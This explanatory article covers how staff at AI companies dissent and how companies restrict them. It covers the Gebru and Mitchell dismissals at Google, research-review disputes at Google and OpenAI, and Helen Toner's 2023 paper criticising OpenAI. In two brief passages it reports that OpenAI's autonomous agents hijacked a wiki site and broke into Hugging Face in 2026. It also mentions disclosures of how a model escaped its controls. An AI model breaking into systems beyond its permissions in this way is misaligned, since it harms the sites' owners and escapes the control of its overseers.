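# Public Statements and Dissent by Staff at AI Companies, and How Internal Disagreements Are Settled

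## Who speaks for an AI company, and the means of settling a disagreement

Employees of artificial intelligence companies sometimes publicly criticise their employer or the industry as a whole in research papers, social media posts, open letters, resignation notes and interviews. The companies respond with contract terms, review procedures and occasionally dismissal. The best-known disputes have arisen at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general AI models. Many of these disputes involve safety staff, whose job is to study, test or reduce the risks of those models.

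AI is unusual among industries in that the heads of several leading companies have themselves warned that their technology could do enormous harm, while hardly anyone outside can examine an unreleased model or read the internal test results. As Nolan (2026) put it in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. An employee who speaks up is therefore one of the few other sources of information, and it matters a good deal what role that employee speaks in and who has the power to settle the disagreement.

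### Four kinds of speech

An official statement is one that the company makes or approves on its own behalf, such as a blog post, a safety report that accompanies a new model, or an executive's testimony to a legislature. The company is responsible for its contents. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) is an example. It names OpenAI as its author, sets out the company's position on regulation, and denies that any outside political group speaks for the company.

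Employees can also sign a statement in a personal capacity, usually with a line such as "views my own". Under OpenAI's statement, its employees may donate to campaigns or advise them, and when they do, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

An internal objection may be a remark in a meeting, a memo to the head of research, or a formal report under a written procedure such as OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). This kind of speech is the hardest to count because outsiders may never learn of it.

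In an anonymous leak, an employee gives non-public information to someone outside the company, often a journalist, without attaching their name. Strictly, a whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, though the press tends to use the word for any leaker. Only some whistleblower reports are protected disclosures, for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee. Anonymity shields the source, but it also keeps readers from judging what the source was in a position to know and brings uninvolved colleagues under suspicion.

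The formal distinction between official and personal statements blurs when the speaker leads a safety team. Readers pay attention to such a person because of the job, and the person's opinion draws on what they learned in it. The company also issues official statements on the same subject, often drafted by the same team. If the company states in a safety report that a model's risks are acceptable and the head of the team then posts a personal concern about them, most readers will take the post as a correction to the report, even if it carries a disclaimer. An engineer's post about housing policy does not cause this problem. OpenAI acknowledged the general difficulty in its 2026 statement, writing that the political activities of its employees "can raise questions about what OpenAI believes".

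Where the communications department decides who may give interviews, a researcher who hopes for permission next time has a reason to leave out his or her bluntest opinions. Even if everything the researcher says is true, listeners may then mistake the measured optimism they hear for his or her full view.

### What the company holds

Companies most often restrict what employees say through confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to disclose the company's non-public information. Employees are often unsure what these agreements cover, and that doubt makes them more reluctant to speak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on having outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules, lists fear of breaching such an agreement among the reasons employees might withhold information from external reviewers. It recommends that managers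 explain exactly what the agreement covers and that reviewers hold private interviews with credible anonymity.

A non-disparagement clause restricts more than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids criticism of the company even when the critic uses only public facts. For example, a former employee who thinks a published test result shows that a model was released too early could say so under a confidentiality agreement alone, but not under a non-disparagement clause. If the contract also forbids the signer to mention the clause, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee who stays silent has no complaints or is barred from voicing them.

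A company can use its control of equity to get people to sign such a clause. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar units, which employees earn over several years; vested equity is the part already earned. While a company is unlisted, holders generally need it to arrange or permit a sale, so even vested equity may be worth little in cash without its cooperation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by the AI news site The Decoder, had left on good terms and had no plans to criticise anyone. He wrote that he signed a secret non-disparagement agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". OpenAI has since withdrawn those terms.

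In pre-publication review, a company checks its staff's research before they may publish it. Reviewers look for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but they can also look for anything that might embarrass the company. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their review around 2022, as both began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described the process there as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments mostly concerned appearances and seldom the quality of the work. This is one anonymous person's memory. The same person also said that researchers start to avoid projects they expect to have trouble publishing, which would be true under any strict review and would not show up in a count of rejected papers. OpenAI has denied suppressing research, and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher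 Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports a spokesperson's reply that the company had expanded its economic research.

Finally, a company can dismiss the employee. In nearly all of the United States, employment is "at will", so an employer may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless the law forbids that reason. The company does not have to prove misconduct to a neutral party first. An employee who believes the real reason was unlawful has to bring a claim afterwards, usually without access to the company's internal messages. Employers generally face stricter requirements under European law, which matters for a company like Google DeepMind, with its headquarters in London. Dismissal also has a chilling effect, meaning that remaining staff stay silent because they fear the same treatment.

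### What staff hold

Staff also have ways to influence a company, most of which depend on their scarcity. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, analysed AI researchers as workers in a wage negotiation and found that they had substantial bargaining power, since a company loses a lot if it fails to reach agreement with people it cannot easily replace. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) contrasts them with gig and contract workers, who have less specialised skills and less freedom to move. Researchers and engineers also influence a system while it is being built, before there is a finished product to protest against.

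Staff with scarce skills have more leverage when they could join a rival, because the employer's loss would be a competitor's gain. Managers can take this threat into account even if nobody makes it. It probably works less well for safety staff than for the engineers who make models more capable, because an executive who regards safety testing as a delay may not mind having less of it. Staff also lose leverage as their skills become less scarce, whether because more people train in the field or because AI systems take over part of the research. The second possibility was remote when Belfield wrote in 2020.

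A company that wants regulators and customers to trust its account of its own models benefits from employing researchers whom outsiders respect. When one of them leaves and gives a reason, the company can fill the post within weeks, but the public credibility it loses is harder to replace.

A collective letter makes it awkward to single out one signer for punishment and lets hesitant employees see how many colleagues agree with them. Letters often depend on earlier speech, such as a leak. In the 2018 dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to classify drone video, Google workers first leaked information to the press and signed their open letter only after the resulting reports, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). The leak informed colleagues who might sign.

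### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways the managers of a firm, an organisation or a state find out that its performance is slipping. One is exit, when customers stop buying or members leave and managers notice the losses. The other is voice, which Hirschman defined broadly as any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs. He included petitions to the managers in charge, appeals over their heads, and protests meant to stir up public opinion, so a quiet memo and an open letter both count. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that discourages exit and so gives voice time to work. Loyalty in this sense differs from obedience, and a loyal member may be the one who complains most.

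A researcher might think that a model due out in two weeks needs another month of testing. She could choose exit, resigning to take a university post without explanation, in which case her managers may never learn why she left. She could instead use voice, writing to the head of research and then, if refused, to the board's safety committee. If the committee also refuses and the model comes out on time, she might stay out of loyalty, because she believes the company can still be put right, and start collecting evidence for the next release.

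Hirschman was interested in how exit, voice and loyalty affect one another. Managers listen harder to a complaint from someone who could plausibly leave. But when leaving is very easy, people leave instead of arguing, and the first to go tend to be those who care most about quality and would have argued hardest. Each departure on principle from a safety team can therefore leave behind a group less inclined to object.

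Hirschman also saw that people cannot escape the effects of some organisations by leaving. A parent who moves a child from a public to a private school still lives among people educated at the public school. Likewise, Mara would still live in a world with the model in it after leaving the company. In such cases, Hirschman argued, the member resigns in protest and continues the fight from outside, combining exit with voice. This has happened repeatedly at AI companies, and Fortune (2026) called dramatic public resignations "not uncommon" in the industry. Contracts can still restrict what former staff say, and Belfield noted that limits on AI workers' public statements tend to outlast their employment.

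Staying also carries a risk, because dissenters can lose influence once their objections become predictable. Hirschman's example was President Lyndon Johnson's administration, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War became recognised as the house dissenters. They could speak freely, which eased their consciences, but their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. A safety team runs the same risk if everybody expects it to object at every release.

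### How a disagreement ends

Disputes between staff and an AI company can end in several ways, and a single dispute may pass through more than one of them:

- An executive decides. This is the ordinary course in any company. The chief executive or head of research hears the objection, then releases the model or delays it, and the public seldom learns that anyone objected.
- A board or safety committee decides. For this to differ from an executive's decision, the body needs the power to overrule the executive and some source of information other than the executive.
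- Staff pressure changes the decision, as when so many employees sign a letter that the company gives up a contract.
- The dissenter leaves. The decision stands, and any further argument takes place outside, within whatever limits the person's contracts set.
- The company dismisses the dissenter. If it cites a breach of confidentiality, outsiders must try to work out whether the breach or the opinion cost the person the job, generally without seeing the evidence.
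- An outside authority steps in: a court, a regulator or a legislature. In autumn 2026, as Nolan reported, California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks, and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI.

When an employee resigns or is dismissed over a dispute, the question that started it, such as whether a model was safe to release, remains unanswered. An outside authority may not answer it either, but it can compel a company to hand over documents, which no employee can do.

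### How far a company should control what its staff say

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Details of how a developer trains its models can be very valuable to competitors, including those backed by a foreign state. Security is a particular concern with safety disclosures, because a description of how a model escaped its controls may show others how to break them. Leaks can also make staff less candid. People who expect to read their words in a newspaper write fewer memos and invite fewer sceptics to meetings, so a leak intended to promote safety can weaken the next internal objection. Finally, a company has a fair interest in not having one employee's opinion reported as its own.

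These reasons justify some restrictions much better than others. The need to protect trade secrets and security justifies confidentiality agreements and narrow pre-publication review, but not non-disparagement clauses, which also cover criticism that discloses no secret. The risk that an employee's views will be mistaken for the company's justifies requiring a clear disclaimer, perhaps a stricter one for senior staff, but hardly justifies requiring silence. Candour is a reason to loosen restrictions as well as to impose them, since employees who fear dismissal are no franker in meetings than those who fear leaks.

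The case for letting staff speak starts from how little outsiders can see. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article, argues for turning to whistleblowers because AI systems are opaque and because trade secrecy and copyright law obstruct disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise gives whistleblowers a potentially "critical role in surfacing misconduct". A 2026 incident lends this some support. OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hijacked a German wiki site, and the company disclosed it only after independent researchers had found out. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, put the delay at weeks, while Nolan cited reports of months. This is good evidence that a company may withhold bad news, but we can only guess whether staff who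 were freer to speak would have revealed it sooner.

Companies reply that employees can object internally. OpenAI (2026), introducing its policy on raising concerns, described "rigorous debate about AI" as essential to safety. AIWI, a group that advises insiders at AI companies, warns them against relying on such assurances. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This shows that internal reporting does not guarantee protection from retaliation, but not that it is riskier than reporting externally. If nearly all whistleblowers first tell a manager, they will make up nearly all retaliation cases too.

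Employees can also be wrong. A single researcher sees only part of the evidence, and a critic who respects confidentiality cannot publish even that part, so the public has to take the warning on trust, much as it would the company's reassurance. Nolan quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, as doubting that the law should protect disclosures to private safety groups.

Third-party evaluators such as METR, which test a company's models or examine its incidents, could in principle supply the facts without any employee breaking a rule. If they had full access, the case for unauthorised disclosure would be much weaker. Their access has so far been limited. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI gave METR and another group, Redwood Research, six days of access. Turner, Scorah and Koch object that under any voluntary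 arrangement a company shares only what it wants to share.

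## Review of research before publication: Google in 2020 and later cases

Outsiders know more about Google's late-2020 dispute over pre-publication review than about any other such dispute at an AI company, because both sides' emails reached the press within days. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social harms of AI. Gebru was well known for research showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women far more often than white men. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, traced the disputed paper to September 2020. That month, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict words. Bender had not, and they decided to write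 a paper with a graduate student and several of Gebru's colleagues.

### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier research and reported no new experiments. They asked whether the benefits of the race to build ever larger language models outweighed the drawbacks, starting with energy use. One estimate they cited put the emissions from training a single model, including an automated search for its best design, at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. They argued that the benefits of such models go mostly to people who are already well off, while climate change hits poor communities first.

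Their second concern was training data. Text collected from the internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, and they argued that it also overrepresents racist and misogynistic views. The collections had also grown too large for anyone to document their contents.

They also doubted that the models' high scores on language tests meant much. They argued that a model learns which forms of words go together but has no access to meaning, so money spent on beating the tests might bring researchers no closer to machines that understand language. Readers still supply a meaning whenever they see fluent text. The authors called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability. They warned that extremists could use one to mass-produce recruitment posts, and recalled that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated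 his "good morning" as "attack them".

They recommended that developers weigh the environmental impact first, collect only as much data as they can document, and put more effort into research that does not need larger models. An academic who read the submitted version told Simonite that it was "middle of the road". But the paper mentioned BERT, a Google language model that the company already used in its search engine, more than a dozen times.

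### The order to withdraw it

Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020 and received approval the next day, according to Vice. She and her co-authors then sent it to an academic conference. When Gebru described the project that autumn to Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice and told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She gave Gebru until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. She gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing criticisms of the paper, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not send to her. According to Gebru's recollection and her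 notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits. It said that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply that asked how she could revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn it or removed the names. On Tuesday, 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future work. Otherwise, she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women and their allies in Google Brain, her team's AI laboratory. In it, she accused the company of silencing marginalised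 people and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, the documents changed nothing.

The next day Kacholia turned down the deal and ended Gebru's employment immediately. She cited parts of Gebru's email to the mailing list as "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Dean emailed the research staff on Thursday. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published both emails in full. Gebru wrote hers before she lost her job, so the last row of the table takes her account from her later public statements.

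| | Gebru's account | Dean's account |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | She told the policy and public relations staff about the paper before writing it, and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. | The authors gave one day's notice when Google requires two weeks, and submitted the paper without waiting for feedback. |
| Reason for the order | Managers would not say who had objected, and offered only to have a "privileged and confidential" document read to her. | The paper "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased. |
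| What she did next | She answered every objection she could identify. Managers ignored her reply and repeated the order. | She made her staying conditional on learning the name of everyone consulted and their exact feedback. |
| End of employment | Google fired her. | Google accepted "her decision to resign". |

The two accounts of the timing are compatible, because Dean described a rule that Google does not seem to have enforced. A staff group, Google Walkout for Real Change, published figures showing that most approvals came just before a paper's deadline and 41% came after it. The group supported Gebru, so it had a reason to look for such figures.

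Dean's complaint about missing research is a less convincing reason for withdrawing the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found 128 references in the draft, including some to work on smaller models and on measuring bias, which the authors considered insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Even if Dean was right, authors normally fix such a gap by adding citations, and Gebru had asked what to change. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper. If Gebru's notes are accurate, the document Bengio read to her objected that the paper made technology Google was using look bad, a point Dean left out of his email.

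The argument over whether she resigned or was fired is mostly about words. She had said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them and chose an earlier date. Vice argued that California law treats this as a firing. Google had a better case on the mailing-list email, since few employers would welcome a manager telling hundreds of colleagues to give up on a company programme. But that complaint was about her conduct as a manager, not the quality of the research.

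Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the decision on the paper. Simonite could not determine who had first objected to it, or why. Google told him that managers had been guarded with their feedback partly because they feared Gebru would share it around the company. Some colleagues suspected a turf war between her team and other responsible AI teams that had closer ties to Google's products.

The paper appeared in March 2021, and none of the listed authors gave Google as an affiliation. Gebru gave Black in AI, a group she had co-founded. The last author is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. The affiliation given for that name, "The Aether", is probably a joke about the title of Gebru's six-page reply, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".

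### The protest and Mitchell's dismissal

Within two days of Gebru announcing her departure, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 outside supporters had signed a letter accusing the company of "unprecedented research censorship" and retaliation. By 15 December, the totals had passed 2,600 and 4,300, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reported that a group of Google AI researchers had also demanded from management Kacholia's removal from their reporting line, an apology, and Gebru's reinstatement.

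Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had already written to all staff on 9 December. Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) quoted him as saying he was sorry that Gebru's departure had "led some in our community to question their place at Google". He promised a review that would consider "de-escalation strategies", among other things. Gebru objected that the memo offered "no plans for accountability", and said it expressed regret for how things had played out but not for what Google had done to her.

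Mitchell, still at Google, criticised the company under her own name. She told Reuters in December that blocking papers on grounds unrelated to good peer review amounted to "a serious problem of censorship", and in January she used Twitter to mock Pichai's handling of the affair. Simonite's sources inside Google said she had also written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January, saying that she had triggered an internal security system, and dismissed her on 19 February 2021.

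Google told Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021) that it had found multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both statements could be true, since an employee who copies records to support a discrimination complaint may well break a security policy, and an employer that wants to get rid of a critic may enforce that policy more strictly than usual. Judging how far each applied here would require seeing the files and knowing how Google had treated other staff in similar cases.

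### What Google changed

Google announced the results of Pichai's review on the day it dismissed Mitchell, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Dean wrote that the company should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity" and apologised to staff, though not to Gebru directly. Google said it would judge executives partly on diversity goals and double the human resources staff working on employee retention. Human resources would also review "sensitive" departures, according to *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*, a CNN report reposted by Soga TV. Dean conceded that the review of papers had too many overlapping parts and that staff could not always tell which topics counted as sensitive. He promised a single process that would make clear who was accountable at each step.

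At a staff meeting the same day, Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said that teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide researchers through review. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* drew on a recording of the meeting.

These measures dealt with the complaint that the process was obscure, but did less about the complaint that people with a commercial interest could stop a paper. Dean had also promised firmer guidance on Google's "research goals and priorities", and a Google source told Simonite this meant that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Google also put its responsible-AI teams, including what remained of Gebru and Mitchell's, under one executive, Marian Croak. Bengio left for Apple. Nine Democrats in Congress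 wrote to Pichai to question Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI, and the conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor.

### Quality control and control of criticism

Internal review can improve a paper in much the same way as journal review. A colleague who knows the field points out a mistake, and the authors respond or correct it before publication. Dean said that Google aimed for this and wanted "to rival peer-reviewed journals" in rigour.

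A company can use the same procedure to soften criticism. A reviewer from public relations or a product team asks for a milder sentence, and the authors give in because they need the approval. After a few rounds they learn which sentences cause trouble and stop writing them. The same comment can serve either purpose. "You have left out recent work on efficiency" is good advice if reviewers would also send back a paper that praised language models and left out recent work on their harms. If they would approve that paper, they are only using the standard to hold up unwelcome results.

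Google had tightened its procedure months before the dispute. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report, described an extra round of review that began in June 2020, in addition to the usual check for trade secrets and similar problems. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain subjects, including face analysis, race, gender, political affiliation, the oil industry, China, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

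Some of this is reasonable. A study that sorts people by race or political views can harm them, and a researcher may not see the legal problem. But harm to people does not explain why Google's own services were on the list, or why public relations staff had to be consulted. The edits that Reuters documented also go beyond preventing harm:

- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems, the kind YouTube uses, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version the authors wrote instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. They also took out every reference to Google products.
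- After a request from reviewers, the authors of a paper on understanding foreign languages toned down a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.
- Researchers had shown that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. In a draft they explained how this might break copyright or European privacy law. The published paper omitted the legal risks.

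The first case comes closest to suppression, because the edits turned a warning into a recommendation and readers could not have known. The third is harder to judge. A company understandably doesn't want its own staff to suggest in print that it may be breaking the law, but readers concerned about privacy lost information they would have wanted. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in a long internal email about lawyers' changes to what was apparently the same paper, and compared the changes to "Big Brother stepping in".

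Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review, so these cases are weak evidence of why Google treated her as it did. They do make her broader complaint more believable. She told MIT Technology Review that policy and public relations staff had "watered down" her team's results before. It is hard to tell how common this was. Dean said Google had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, and Reuters found three cases in which the company had asked authors to be less negative. Neither figure covers papers that researchers decided not to write. Bender told Alabama Public Radio that she could not imagine the episode not having a chilling effect on Google researchers, who would now be "looking over their shoulder".

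In April 2021, some of the founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. Disclosure would not stop a company from demanding changes, but readers of the recommendation paper would have known that a Google manager had reviewed its tone.

### Later cases at Google and OpenAI

The next dispute at Google concerned a paper that criticised the company's own research. Google scientists, Dean among them, had published an article in *Nature* on using AI to design computer chips, and Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, led a team that wrote a rebuttal. Google refused to publish it and soon afterwards dismissed him, according to four anonymous employees cited in TechLife's *Google AI With High-end Atmosphere, Academic Dark "Vanity Fair"*, a retelling of a 2022 New York Times report. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president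 of research, replied that the company had examined the rebuttal's claims closely and found that it fell short of its standards. Google may have been right, but it had an interest in the original result and its head of AI had co-written the article, so a verdict from outside reviewers would have carried more weight.

By 2025 competition had become a larger reason for holding papers back. That April the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. On a forum for computer science authors, cqsyf (2025) called the embargo "no minor policy tweak" and saw it as a sign that large technology companies were changing their attitude to open science. DeepMind said that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its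 updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

Such an embargo is easier to defend than an instruction about tone. It protects methods that a rival could copy, and the paper can still appear unchanged six months later. It suits findings about a model's faults less well, because outsiders need those while people are using the model. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had resisted a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with rivals, and had blocked another on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. If both accounts are right, the company was avoiding controversy as well as protecting its own product.

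At OpenAI the disagreement was about economics. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on its economic research team, left in September 2025, the same month he and colleagues published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. In December, Wired reported that he had written to colleagues in a parting message about a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm of the company. Wired's sources said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and favoured results that made its products look good.

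OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in an internal memo that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but that because it was itself putting AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research about problems. OpenAI also said it had expanded its economic research, but this does not answer Cunningham's complaint, because a bigger team could still face pressure over its conclusions. His complaint is also harder to check than those at Google, where Reuters could compare a draft on recommendation systems with the published text. A study that OpenAI's economists were discouraged from starting would leave no draft.

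## A board member's paper criticising OpenAI, 2023

In October 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to a paper by Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board. Google could hold back its researchers' papers because it employed them, but Altman could not give Toner orders. She had sat on the board since 2021, according to Fortune (2024), and worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company, and the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive. Weeks after the paper came out, Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman. He was back within days, and she left the board.

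### ChatGPT and Claude as signals

In CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Anyone can promise to be careful, so a promise alone tells the listener little. The authors recommended costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. They described four kinds:

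- Tying hands means making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test a model, so that breaking it is embarrassing.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as when a government pays for large testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with a lasting commitment to account for the AI chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender may recover them later. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

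The paper has three case studies, on military AI, democratic governments and large language models. The third compares how OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, tried to signal caution. OpenAI had published a "system card", a document on a model's risks and how the company had tested for them, alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude. The authors thought OpenAI's card had worked less well as a signal because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. By waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, they wrote, Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". They classed the revenue it might have lost as an installment cost. Orland (2023), covering the dispute for Ars Technica, quoted their description of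 Anthropic's decision "not to productize its technology".

The criticism was fairly mild. The authors mainly blamed ChatGPT's release for haste at other companies, and they hedged even that claim with the word "appeared". But they did present a direct competitor as the better example. Their argument also has a gap, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is delaying a product out of caution or because it isn't ready.

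### Altman's objection

In an email obtained by The New York Times, Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner. Al-Sibai summarised the newspaper's report in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Altman considered the paper dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner had defended the paper as an academic study of how hard it is for the public to read the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. Altman wrote that he did not feel he and Toner were "on the same page on the damage of all this".

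According to people familiar with the matter, Toner also told the board that she wished she had phrased things better. She had been writing for academics and had not expected a wider readership.

Like Altman, Ilya Sutskever disliked the paper. Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was also a director and later voted to dismiss Altman. In October 2025 he gave sworn testimony in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he called publishing the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He did not remember what the criticism was, only that the paper had praised Anthropic.

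Altman was right that readers would give a director's words extra weight. The link to the federal investigation is less clear, because the investigation concerned OpenAI's handling of data and the disputed passage was about the timing of product releases. The paper had also attracted little notice before the press reported the quarrel over it.

### Whether he tried to have her removed

Altman almost certainly wanted Toner off the board. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* repeated the Times's report that he had sought her removal. Sutskever testified that he had discussed the idea with Altman and had, "at least at one point", expressed support for it. A person familiar with Altman's perspective told The New Yorker in late 2023 that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" about it but denied trying to manipulate the board. In March 2024 Altman wrote on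 social media that he had believed a former board member was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the situation with "more grace and care".

The disagreement is over how Altman went about it. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that after the paper appeared, Altman started lying to other directors to push her out. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, was more specific when she testified at the Musk trial in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Altman had misled another board member by claiming that McCauley intended to remove Toner. McCauley knew first-hand what she intended, but she could have learned what Altman told the other director only from someone who took part in that conversation.

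The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she also told the court the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that she, Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman had described himself shortly before as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

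A chief executive who thinks a director has harmed the organisation may reasonably tell the other directors so. Misreporting one director's opinion to win over another would be much more serious, because the directors can supervise him only if they know what their colleagues think.

### How a director differs from an employee

Unlike an employee, Toner had no manager at OpenAI who could order her to withdraw the paper and recommend her dismissal if she refused. Altman was one of six directors, and his reprimand had no more formal force than a complaint from any other colleague. He needed other directors' votes to remove her. The paper also did not have to pass OpenAI's pre-publication review, since Toner had written it in her job at Georgetown.

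Directors also have different duties from employees. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert witness for Musk, whose side paid him $1,500 an hour. He told the jury that the directors of a non-profit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They do not run it from day to day, but they choose the chief executive, judge his work and may dismiss him if he is not advancing the mission. An employee who decides that the chief executive is failing the mission cannot dismiss him, even if she has good evidence.

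OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, which is not the same as keeping the company in business. Sutskever recalled a meeting after Altman's dismissal at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was "definitely" wrong at that point. In her first interview after leaving the board, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She said he argued that the directors would breach their duties if the company fell apart.

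Whether a director should criticise the organisation in print remains an open question. Toner could raise objections at board meetings and vote on them, which few employees can do, so she had less need of a public outlet. Because she was a director, readers may also have credited her with more inside knowledge than she had. According to The Verge's live notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

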